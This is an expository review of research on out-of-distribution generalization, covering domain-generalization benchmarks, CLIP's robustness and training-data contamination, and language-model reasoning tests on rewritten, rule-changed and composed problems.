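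"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported that ordinary training beat the best published average on the four datasets where it made the comparison. Ordinary training scored 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS, and 67.5% against 65.5% on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles. The paper attributes these results to a larger network, random changes to the training images and careful tuning. The older methods might also have gained from these improvements, so the fairer comparison is the one where every method had them.

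| Accuracy (%) | Seven datasets, settings chosen on training domains | Seven datasets, settings chosen on test domain | Colored MNIST, chosen on training domains | Colored MNIST, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 69.2 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 68.4 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 69.1 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 69.4 | 51.8 | 63.4 |

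CORAL and MMD push a network's features to have similar distributions in all training domains. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, regardless of how the settings were chosen.

### Choosing settings without the test domain

Choosing hyperparameters by their accuracy in the test domain inflates results because it uses labels that a real user would not have. If 20 settings of a useless method differ in test-domain accuracy only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best will score about 3.7 points above their average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used separate images from the test domain for choosing and for scoring. This does not remove the gain, because the chosen setting does suit that domain, but a user without labelled data from the domain could not have found it.

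The problem is worse when researchers tune a new method on the test domain but its baseline on the training domains. In DomainBed, IRM leads ordinary training by 2.2 points when they are tuned this way. When both are tuned on the same kind of domain, IRM is either 0.3 points ahead or 1.0 behind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, because any such rule is an assumption about how the new domain will relate to the old ones.

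One alternative is to hold out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on the held-out domains. This resembles the final test more closely, but average accuracy for ordinary training fell to 63.8%. Most of the loss came from Colored MNIST, where accuracy dropped from 52.0% to 34.2%. With so few domains, accuracy on the held-out domain may not predict accuracy on the test domain well.

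### Shifts from real applications

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. Classifying sketches after training on photographs is more artificial, since anyone who needed a sketch classifier could label some sketches. In iWildCam, a model identifies 182 animal species in photographs from automatic cameras and is tested on photographs from new cameras. The score is macro F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. In Camelyon17, the test slides come from a new hospital. CivilComments tests subpopulation shift in the detection of toxic online comments. Comments are grouped by the identities they mention, and the score is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

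| Score | Ordinary training, ID | Ordinary training, OOD | CORAL, OOD | IRM, OOD | Group DRO, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy, %) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| CivilComments (worst group, %) | 92.2 (all test comments) | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Koh and colleagues chose settings on further domains that were in neither the training nor the test set, such as a separate group of cameras. This avoids using the test domain but requires more labelled domains. Even so, IRM halved the iWildCam score. The clear exception is CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. (The gains of CORAL and IRM there came from showing the minority group more often during training.)

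A model's OOD score can also be lower than its ID score because the new domain is harder. Wheat heads, for instance, are harder to count where the plants grow densely, even for a model trained in that region. A better comparison tests two models on the same new domain, with only one trained on some of that domain's data. Koh and colleagues did this for wheat and still found a drop from 63.3% to 49.6%. For iWildCam they compared scores on different cameras, which is reasonable because the cameras were assigned at random. The Camelyon17 gap is less certain because the ID and OOD scores come from different hospitals and the OOD score had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across training runs.

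WILDS cannot show how often real shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large performance drops. They left out several real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including the shift to new locations in object recognition for self-driving cars.

### Were these the right tests?

Defenders of invariance methods reply that these comparisons often test the methods on a problem they were not built to solve. Krueger and colleagues do not expect IRM to beat ordinary training under pure covariate shift, because there is no unstable clue for it to remove, and they note that Arjovsky and colleagues recognised this limit themselves. Ye and colleagues estimate that the shift in PACS is almost purely diversity shift, while that in Colored MNIST is correlation shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also identify Colored MNIST as the only one of their seven datasets where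 the domain affects the relation between image and label.

DomainBed's results support part of this reply. With settings chosen on the test domain, IRM beat ordinary training by almost 12 percentage points on Colored MNIST and came close to 75%, the highest accuracy possible from digit shape alone. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%, so an average over all seven hides IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST.

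With settings chosen on the training domains, IRM did no better than ordinary training on Colored MNIST, because models that use colour score higher on validation images from those domains. A correlation shift therefore undermines the choice of settings as well as the training. To benefit from IRM, users need validation data where the misleading clue does not predict the label, or must know in advance how strong to make the penalty. The reply also does not explain why CORAL and MMD, which do target differences in the inputs, gained almost nothing on average.

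### Tables of data

For tabular data, the baseline to beat is boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, finance, education and public policy. They tuned each method with 100 trials and chose settings using only ID data. The best tuned boosted trees lost 1.3 points of accuracy when predicting income in a new region and 34.5 points when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly. Like WILDS, TableShift includes only tasks that showed a gap between ID and OOD performance.

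No method consistently beat boosted trees. Some methods, including IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO, tended to narrow the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but by lowering ID accuracy rather than raising OOD accuracy. The size of the gap is therefore a poor target by itself, since a model that falls from 82% to 79% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 90% to 80% but is less accurate on both distributions.

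The gap between ID and OOD accuracy tended to be larger where the frequency of the two labels had changed more (label shift), with a correlation of 0.71. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the gap and their measures of covariate or concept shift. Methods designed for label shift did not close the gap, and often lowered both ID and OOD accuracy.

Causal theory suggests using only features that cause the outcome. Smoking causes lung disease, while an inhaler prescription is a consequence of it. Prescribing habits may differ between countries, so a model that uses only causes should transfer better. Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) on 16 tasks, many of them from TableShift. For each task, they compared models restricted to the likely causes with models that used all the features. The models with all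 the features were more accurate in every task, both ID and OOD, and the causal models' accuracy did not drop any less from ID to OOD.

This does not refute the theory, which concerns protection against arbitrary changes in the non-causal features. Those features may change only moderately between real domains, in which case discarding them loses more accuracy than it preserves. Recorded causes are also incomplete. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) used the lists of Nastl and Hardt to test a rule-learning method designed to find causes. The method found more of the listed causes than the standard version did on four of six TableShift datasets, but finding causes is a different goal from predicting accurately.

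Changing the features or the form of the model has worked somewhat better. In *Machine and deep learning performance in out-of-distribution regressions*, Shmuel, Glickman and Lazebnik (2024) ran more than 40,000 comparisons on 15 datasets with numeric targets, using models from linear regression to automatically designed networks. Adding features from symbolic regression, which searches for short formulas that fit the data, improved OOD performance by an average of 3.7% for conventional models and 10.2% for deep learning. ID performance rose by only slightly less, so most of the benefit is better prediction in general rather than robustness to the shift.

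Additive models predict with a sum of curves, each depending on one or two features. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared one with LightGBM, a standard version of boosted trees, on regions they had cut out of the training data. A smooth curve can continue across such a hole, whereas a tree predicts a constant in each of its intervals. The additive model's performance dropped less on 18 of 22 datasets (bootstrap p = 0.006). Its average advantage was 0.25 in R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean, but two datasets account for over 60% of the total advantage and the median is only 0.12. The study began with 40 datasets and excluded 18 after the scores were known, mostly because both models had failed on the OOD data, so the result applies to holes where at least one model could predict something useful.

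### Results from 2025 and 2026

Generative classifiers are the strongest recent challenge to the verdict on specialised training. An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, and can stop learning once a background or other shortcut fits most examples. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how likely the whole image is for each label, so it has to model the object as well as the background. It then chooses the label with the highest p(x|y)p(y). In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They added noise to a test image, had the model estimate the noise once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. To classify comments, they used a language model that receives the label before the text.

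Every model was trained from scratch, and settings were chosen using only in-distribution (ID) data, so this test passes the selection check. The scores are for the worst group, except on Camelyon17, where they are for the new hospital.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary, ID | Ordinary, shifted | Best of three specialised methods, shifted | Generative, ID | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
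| Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 96.8 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 91.2 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 98.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 62.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments | 90.6 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 79.8 | 61.4 |

The generative models had the best shifted score on all five datasets, although their lead on CelebA was tiny and their ID accuracy on CivilComments was almost 11 points lower. Li and colleagues found effective robustness on CelebA and CivilComments, and possibly on Camelyon17. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models followed the same trend as the ordinary ones, so the largest gain in the table came with better ID accuracy. Training from scratch makes the comparison cleaner, but the baselines are weaker than those used in practice. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues had reached 70.0% with group DRO, using a pretrained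 language model and group labels.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed exercise for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their MMDG-Bench has six datasets and 95 combinations of training and test domains. They trained 7,402 networks to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods, choosing settings on the training domains. They conclude that the specialised methods offer only marginal gains and that none is consistently best. One method, MBCD, scored highest on kitchen activities filmed with sound (64.9%, against 59.8% for ordinary training) but lowest on diagnosing motor faults.

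Their results are more favourable to some methods than that conclusion suggests. Three of the eight methods (MOOSA, CMRF and JAT) beat ordinary training in all ten reported average accuracies for models trained on several domains, MOOSA by 1.0 to 8.3 points. Eight of the ten averages reuse the same two video datasets with different inputs, so they are weaker evidence than ten independent comparisons would be. MOOSA mainly adds training tasks, such as predicting one kind of input from another, which may help a network learn from combined inputs even when the domain doesn't change. Its largest lead was on the motors, where it scored 78.2% under new operating conditions and ordinary training scored 69.9%. A network that Dong and colleagues trained directly on data from the new conditions scored 99.9%.

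## Image models retrained without the test domain

The methods in the previous section changed how a network trains but not its training data. A much larger gain on shifted versions of ImageNet came with a change of data in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained to match the pictures in a batch with their captions, a task called contrastive learning. To classify a new picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and CLIP picks the one that fits best. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the task.

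The best version of CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, the same share as ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet itself. CLIP did far better than ResNet-101 on other test sets. The ResNet-101 scores come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024).

| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
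| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 (rebuilt test set) | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| ObjectNet (household objects at odd angles) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 37.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified) | 2.7 | 77.2 |

The ImageNet-A gap is exaggerated because its images were chosen from those that a model similar to ResNet-101 misclassified. This doesn't explain the other gaps, but the two models also differ in size and design. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with a standard network when both used the ResNet-50 design. CLIP scored 60.5% on ImageNet-R, compared with 35.1% for the standard network. Its lead was much smaller on ObjectNet (39.8% to 35.8%), and it scored 10 points lower on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness (accuracy above the trend for ImageNet models) was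 still positive because its ImageNet accuracy was only 59.9%.

CLIP's advantage does not extend to every kind of shift. Wang and colleagues found that on digitally altered images and images designed to fool a classifier, its accuracy was on average 11.8% lower than that of the corresponding standard models. Writing the name of a wrong class on a picture often made CLIP misclassify it.

### Copies of the test images

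CLIP was trained on 400 million web images, which may well include some of the test images. Its developers trained a detector to recognise altered copies of a picture and ran it on 35 test datasets. The median overlap with the training data was 2.2%. They compared accuracy on the copied and uncopied test images, and could attribute at most 0.6 percentage points of any dataset's overall accuracy to copies. They could not check how many copies the detector had missed, and the copied images may have been easier or harder than the rest.

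The developers also tested CLIP on the handwritten digits of MNIST, a kind of image almost entirely absent from its training data. CLIP scored 88.4%, while logistic regression on raw pixels, one of the simplest classifiers, scored 92.5%. The logistic regression had the advantage of training on MNIST digits, which CLIP had not done. Still, the developers concluded that CLIP does little to address the underlying weakness of deep learning on unfamiliar data. In their view, it relies on the assumption that training on such a large and varied collection makes all data effectively in-distribution, and the MNIST result shows that this assumption is easily violated.

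### The images mattered more than the captions

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so its success did not show which change was responsible. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions used in training, the captions used for classification, and the contrastive objective. Miller and colleagues had already ruled out the number of images alone through experiments with random subsets of the training data.

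To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so the researchers traced 463,622 of them to their original titles, descriptions and tags. They trained one network on these images with the Flickr text, using CLIP's method, and another with class labels. The network trained with text roughly followed the same trend as ordinary ImageNet models, so the captions added no robustness.

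One weakness of this comparison is that the best network trained with text reached only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on sketches. But a second experiment supports the conclusion. Fang and colleagues trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and used the matches as labels. This network had no language model but performed about as well as one trained by CLIP's method on the same images.

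They concluded that CLIP's robustness came mainly from the diversity of its training images. Captions help indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied images without labelling each one by hand. The varied images might improve robustness by teaching a network features that work in unfamiliar domains, or they might include the test domains.

### Removing close matches

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, retrained CLIP after removing the training images most similar to the test images. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, which they reduced to about 200 million images by removing duplicates. Their similarity measure, s, compares a CLIP model's representations of two images and reflects both content and style.

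A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified about 35% of test sketches with no close match in its training data, and up to 69% of those with near-exact copies there. However, sketches with many close matches may also be more typical and therefore easier to classify, so this correlation between similarity and accuracy does not by itself show what causes the difference.

The experiment used ImageNet as a yardstick. For each test image t, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image x that was more similar to t than that one:

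remove x if s(t, x) > max s(t, x′), over all x′ in ImageNet's training set.

For example, if the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch had a similarity of 0.6, they removed every LAION image whose similarity to that sketch was above 0.6. After this pruning, no LAION image was closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet image was. They added ImageNet's training images to the pruned collection and trained CLIP from scratch.

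| Training images | Images removed | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 44.0 |
| Without close matches to the sketches | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| Without close matches to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 44.4 |

Retraining CLIP without close matches to the test images lowered its accuracy on sketches by only about 5 points. An ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get roughly 14% of the sketches right, and the retrained CLIP still scored 30 points higher. The close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

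### Sample contamination and domain contamination

The pruning removed copies and near-copies of test items (sample contamination) but left other items of the same kind (domain contamination). If a test image is a sketch of a dog, for example, pruning removes that sketch and others very like it, but the training data may still include thousands of sketches of cats, horses and chairs. A network can learn from these how pencil lines represent fur or legs. It then only has to combine a familiar style with a familiar animal, which is much easier than interpreting a sketch when it has never seen one before.

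Mayilvahanan and colleagues recognised this limit in 2023 and did not claim to measure true OOD performance. That would require a classifier that could find every sketch in the collection, and they doubted that anyone could define the domain clearly enough. For instance, it was unclear whether a photograph of a tattoo should count as a sketch.

A year later, many of the same researchers built such a classifier. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) defined the domains by texture. Images that preserve fine texture are natural, and those with flat or simplified texture, such as paintings, cartoons and sketches, are renditions. Mixed or unclear images are ambiguous, including tattoos where much of the hand or back is visible. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label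 matched the original 93% of the time.

They trained classifiers on these labels and set a strict threshold, so that about 98% of the images accepted into a domain belonged there. By this standard, at least 6.4% of the images in the dataset pruned in 2023 were still renditions, or about 12 million images. Before pruning, the share was at least 7.9%, or about 16 million. So the pruning had removed only about a quarter of the renditions that the classifier could identify with confidence.

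### Removing the whole domain

Using the strict threshold, Mayilvahanan and colleagues extracted 57 million photographs (LAION-Natural) and 16 million renditions from LAION. They then trained the same CLIP design from scratch on different sets of 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, because some images in the rendition sets were ordinary photographs. Each score below is an average over five sets of photographs or seven sets of renditions.

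| Training set (57 million images each) | Photographs (%) | Renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |

The model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample. It was slightly more accurate on photographs, so generally poor object recognition cannot explain the gap. Replacing 13 million of its training photographs with renditions more than doubled its accuracy on renditions and lowered its accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point.

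The model trained on the random sample did well even though only an estimated 8% to 14% of the sample's images, or roughly 5 to 8 million, were renditions. The sample also contained many ambiguous images that may have helped. A model can therefore do well on a test domain that makes up only a small percentage of its web-scale training data.

The photographs-only model scored 17.8% on the cleaned rendition sets and 22.0% on the uncleaned ones, because the uncleaned sets included some photographs that it could recognise. Its accuracy without any exposure to renditions may be below 17.8%, since the domain classifier was imperfect and a few renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural.

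As a control, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed non-photographs from ImageNet's training set and retrained ResNet-50 networks. This made no significant difference to performance on any test set. Renditions were therefore an unfamiliar domain for the older ImageNet models but not for CLIP, so the table at the start of this section compares a model trained on the test domain with one that was not.

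### The robustness that remained

The CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness on the photographs in ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as models trained on unfiltered LAION. Renditions in the training data are therefore not the source of CLIP's robustness to new photographs.

Domain contamination could still be present, however, since LAION-Natural presumably includes many photographs like those in ObjectNet. Nobody has removed those images and retrained the model. Removing them would be harder, because the images in ObjectNet or ImageNet-A do not share a style that a classifier could easily recognise.

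Some ability also carried over from photographs to renditions, since 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with 200 or more classes. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to training sets of different sizes, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. But adding a few renditions improved accuracy on renditions more than adding a much larger number of photographs.

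### Whether the result holds for larger models

These experiments used one size of network, at most 57 million training images and one kind of shift. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on seven times as many images and was about twice as accurate on ImageNet as these models were on photographs. A larger model might therefore transfer more from photographs to renditions.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that training on more images would not close the gap. They repeated the comparison with training sets of 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images. At every size, a model trained on photographs alone had about 0.4 times the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample, on most of the rendition sets. If more data were narrowing the gap, this ratio should have risen. They also point to the earlier evidence that effective robustness depends on the distribution of the training data and not on its size.

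The stable ratio is good evidence against steady improvement with more photographs, but it does not rule out a change at much larger scales. Extending the experiment would take a lot of computing, since training about 28 of these small models took roughly 8,000 hours of processor time on A100 graphics chips. Only 16 million renditions were confidently identified, which also limited the size of the mixed training sets.

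### Vision-language models that answer questions

Newer vision-language models, such as GPT-4o, connect an image network to a language model and answer questions about pictures. Developers often keep the training data private, so outsiders cannot remove a domain and retrain, and must instead look for images that are probably unlike the training data.

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, searched four collections of everyday and street photographs for objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form. They used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each image matched the name of an object in it. An object counted as OOD if its score was very low or if the name of something else matched better. Objects flagged by both models formed the hard set, and those flagged by only one formed the simple set. The tested models had to say whether the image contained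 the object. They also had to answer each question in its negative form, so guessing scores 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary objects | Simple OOD set | Hard OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 73.4 | 65.1 |
| Gemini | 91.1 | 71.8 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7 | 68.7 | 66.3 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7 | 72.4 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4 | 64.7 | 68.7 |

All ten models did much worse on the hard set than on ordinary objects, though newer versions have since replaced them. The test does not show that unfamiliarity caused the errors. A partly hidden cup at the edge of a kitchen photograph is hard to see however many such photographs a model has trained on. Choosing items that CLIP and BLIP-2 scored low selects for this kind of difficulty, as happened with ImageNet-A. Replacing the two scoring models with similar ones changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, so the result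 does not depend on CLIP specifically, but the replacements probably have trouble with the same things.

For open-source models, Lin and colleagues support their claim with an estimate that the training data contain very few matching pairs of images and object names. For closed models such as GPT-4o, they treat the drop in accuracy as evidence that the items are out of distribution, which is the circular argument that the distance check is meant to exclude.

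When Lin and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, Gemini's accuracy on the hard set rose from 63.5% to 73.5%, which suggests that some of its errors did not come from gaps in its training data. The same instruction lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary objects from 92.0% to 78.1%.

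## Altered, new and unsolved problems for language models

Large language models learn from trillions of words that most developers keep private. As with vision-language models, outsiders therefore cannot remove one kind of problem from the training data and retrain. They have to create a problem that is unlikely to be in the data, or argue that it could not be there. Rewriting a published test is the weakest approach, because the data may include thousands of similar questions. A problem that nobody has solved gives stronger evidence, because its solution cannot have been in the data.

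### Rewritten tests

In 2021 OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that became a standard test of arithmetic reasoning. The training data of any model trained on web text since then may include the answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), by Hugh Zhang and colleagues, compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new human-written problems of the same kind and difficulty. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of GSM8K problems, which suggests that their training data included some of those problems.

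*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions than on the originals. Unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop, because the templates often produced larger numbers than the originals, and a score of 90% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3 points.

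Adding a remark that does not change the answer had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, by 17.5 percentage points, and that of one small model by about 65.

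Grade-school problems are now too easy to distinguish leading models. For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of school competition problems. They wrote two versions of each problem, one that the original method still solves and one with a small change that makes the method fail. On the second version, accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both since replaced. The second version is probably harder for anyone, but difficulty alone does not explain why models sometimes applied the original method where it no longer worked.

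Another way to alter a test is to chain two of its problems together. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces a number in the second problem with a value that depends on the answer to the first. For example, if the first answer is X = 7 and the second problem needs Y = 1, the added sentence is "Y is 6 less than X". One small model solved 81.5% of a set of MATH problems in every attempt but only 41.4% of the chained ones. If both halves were typical problems and the link added no difficulty, it should have solved about 0.815² = 66%. A second model, which had further training on ordinary problems, fell from 88.5% to 60.0%, where the same calculation gives 78%. Both models have only 1.5 billion parameters, so the size of the shortfall is weak evidence about the largest models.

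### Changed rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on familiar tasks with a rule changed. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 but 100 in base 9, because 7 + 2 makes nine, written as 0 with 1 carried, and 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. GPT-4 was almost always right on two-digit sums in base 10 but made many more mistakes in base 9. Other tasks included a version of Python that counts from 1 instead of 0 and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. Models usually did better than chance under the new rules but worse than under the usual ones.

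Wu and colleagues checked whether the models had understood the change by asking simple questions about it, such as which number comes next in the new base. They also found that bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, tended to be easier than 9 and 11. The procedure is the same in every base, so this difference probably reflects how often each base occurs in the training data. The test involves concept shift if the input is just the sum, since the same input then has a new answer. But the prompt also states the base, so a model that follows its instructions has the information it needs to answer correctly.

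Later work suggests that models trained to reason step by step depend less on familiar rules, but still depend on them to some extent. Tom McCoy and colleagues tested o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The model handled rare versions of tasks much better than earlier models. However, its accuracy at decoding messages with shifted letters was 92% when the message was a likely sentence and 47% when it was unlikely, although the decoding steps are identical.

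A model can also fail under a changed rule because it is weak at a smaller skill the task requires. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported in 2024 that GPT models did much worse than people at letter puzzles when the alphabet was reordered. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly, and that GPT-4 solved them well when it could run code to count.

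### Chains of thought in a controlled setting

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues asked whether these steps help outside the training data. They trained small transformers from scratch, so they knew all the training data. The models learned to transform short strings by shifting each letter through the alphabet or rotating the string. For instance, shifting ABCD by 13 gives NOPQ, and rotating that by one place gives OPQN.

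The models were always right on combinations of operations they had seen in training. When each operation was familiar but the combination was new, they got 0.01% of the problems exactly right. They also failed on strings of a new length, and sometimes wrote correct steps followed by a wrong answer. Fine-tuning on very few examples of the new kind restored most of the accuracy.

The experiment is good evidence that writing out steps does not by itself produce generalisation, but its models were too small for it to be more than weak evidence about a model whose training on a large part of the web has included composing steps. The main one had four layers, represented each symbol with 32 numbers, and was trained only on the experiment's own data. A large model's training data includes thousands of operations in many combinations, and the compositional tests on synthetic tasks showed that this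 kind of variety is what helps.

### OMEGA

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) controlled the last stage of training in a model that could already do a lot of mathematics. They wrote 40 programs that generate problems and compute the correct answers, in fields from arithmetic to logic puzzles. Each program has levels of complexity, set for example by the size of a matrix, so they could fix how far the test problems were from the training problems before testing any model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems per setting by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

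Models did best on harder versions of the same problem. Accuracy on logic puzzles was about 30% at first. Training on the two lowest difficulty levels raised it by 61 percentage points at those levels and by 53 at the next level up. In geometry, the gains were 31 and only 8 points. Gains shrank quickly at levels further above those used in training. For greatest common divisors, accuracy rose from 6% to 10% at level 3 but stayed at 3% at level 5, even when training included levels 1 to 4.

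Combining skills was harder. In one setting, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, for which the answer is x² + 1. Training did not improve accuracy on these problems. For other pairs of skills, accuracy mostly rose by a few points, and by 15 at most, although accuracy on a single skill had risen by almost 70 points in one case.

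The third kind of test required a method that the training problems did not. A training problem might ask how many five-letter words one can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts. Counting the words with three, two and one Cs separately gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The test problem allows up to n − 1 copies of each of three letters in words of length n, and this case-by-case method becomes impractical as n grows. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings. Only one setting showed a notable gain, of 10 points, and there the model was still using the old method on variants simple enough for it to work.

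On OMEGA's matrix-rank problems, the model solved 70% of the "new" kind before the extra training and 40% afterwards, while its accuracy on the familiar kind rose by 56 points. It must have learned something useful for the new kind in pretraining, and reinforcement learning then pushed it towards the method it was practising. "New" in OMEGA therefore means only that a kind of problem was absent from the 1,000 problems used in the extra training. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions, for example, is a standard method in combinatorics textbooks, so the test measures whether a model switches to a method it has probably read about, not whether it can invent one.

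Sun and colleagues also tested four larger models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, without further training. All four models' accuracy started near 100% and fell towards zero as complexity rose. On matrix problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, its individual calculations became more accurate as complexity rose, which is some evidence against the natural explanation that errors accumulate. The share of its text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to under 40%, while the share devoted to guesses about the answer grew. Another model labelled the text, and the analysis covered only one type of problem, so this shift may not explain the other declines.

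### Whether reinforcement learning adds new skills

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem. An attempt scores v = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its weight in training is

(v − mean of v) / standard deviation of v.

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempts get a weight of about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 3% of the time has a 22% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Training cannot reinforce a method that the model never tries, which helps explain why it rarely produced new methods in OMEGA.

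Yang Yue and colleagues concluded in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing solutions more frequent but adds no new ones. The trained models did better on their first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so a large rise in first-attempt accuracy need not involve any new ability.

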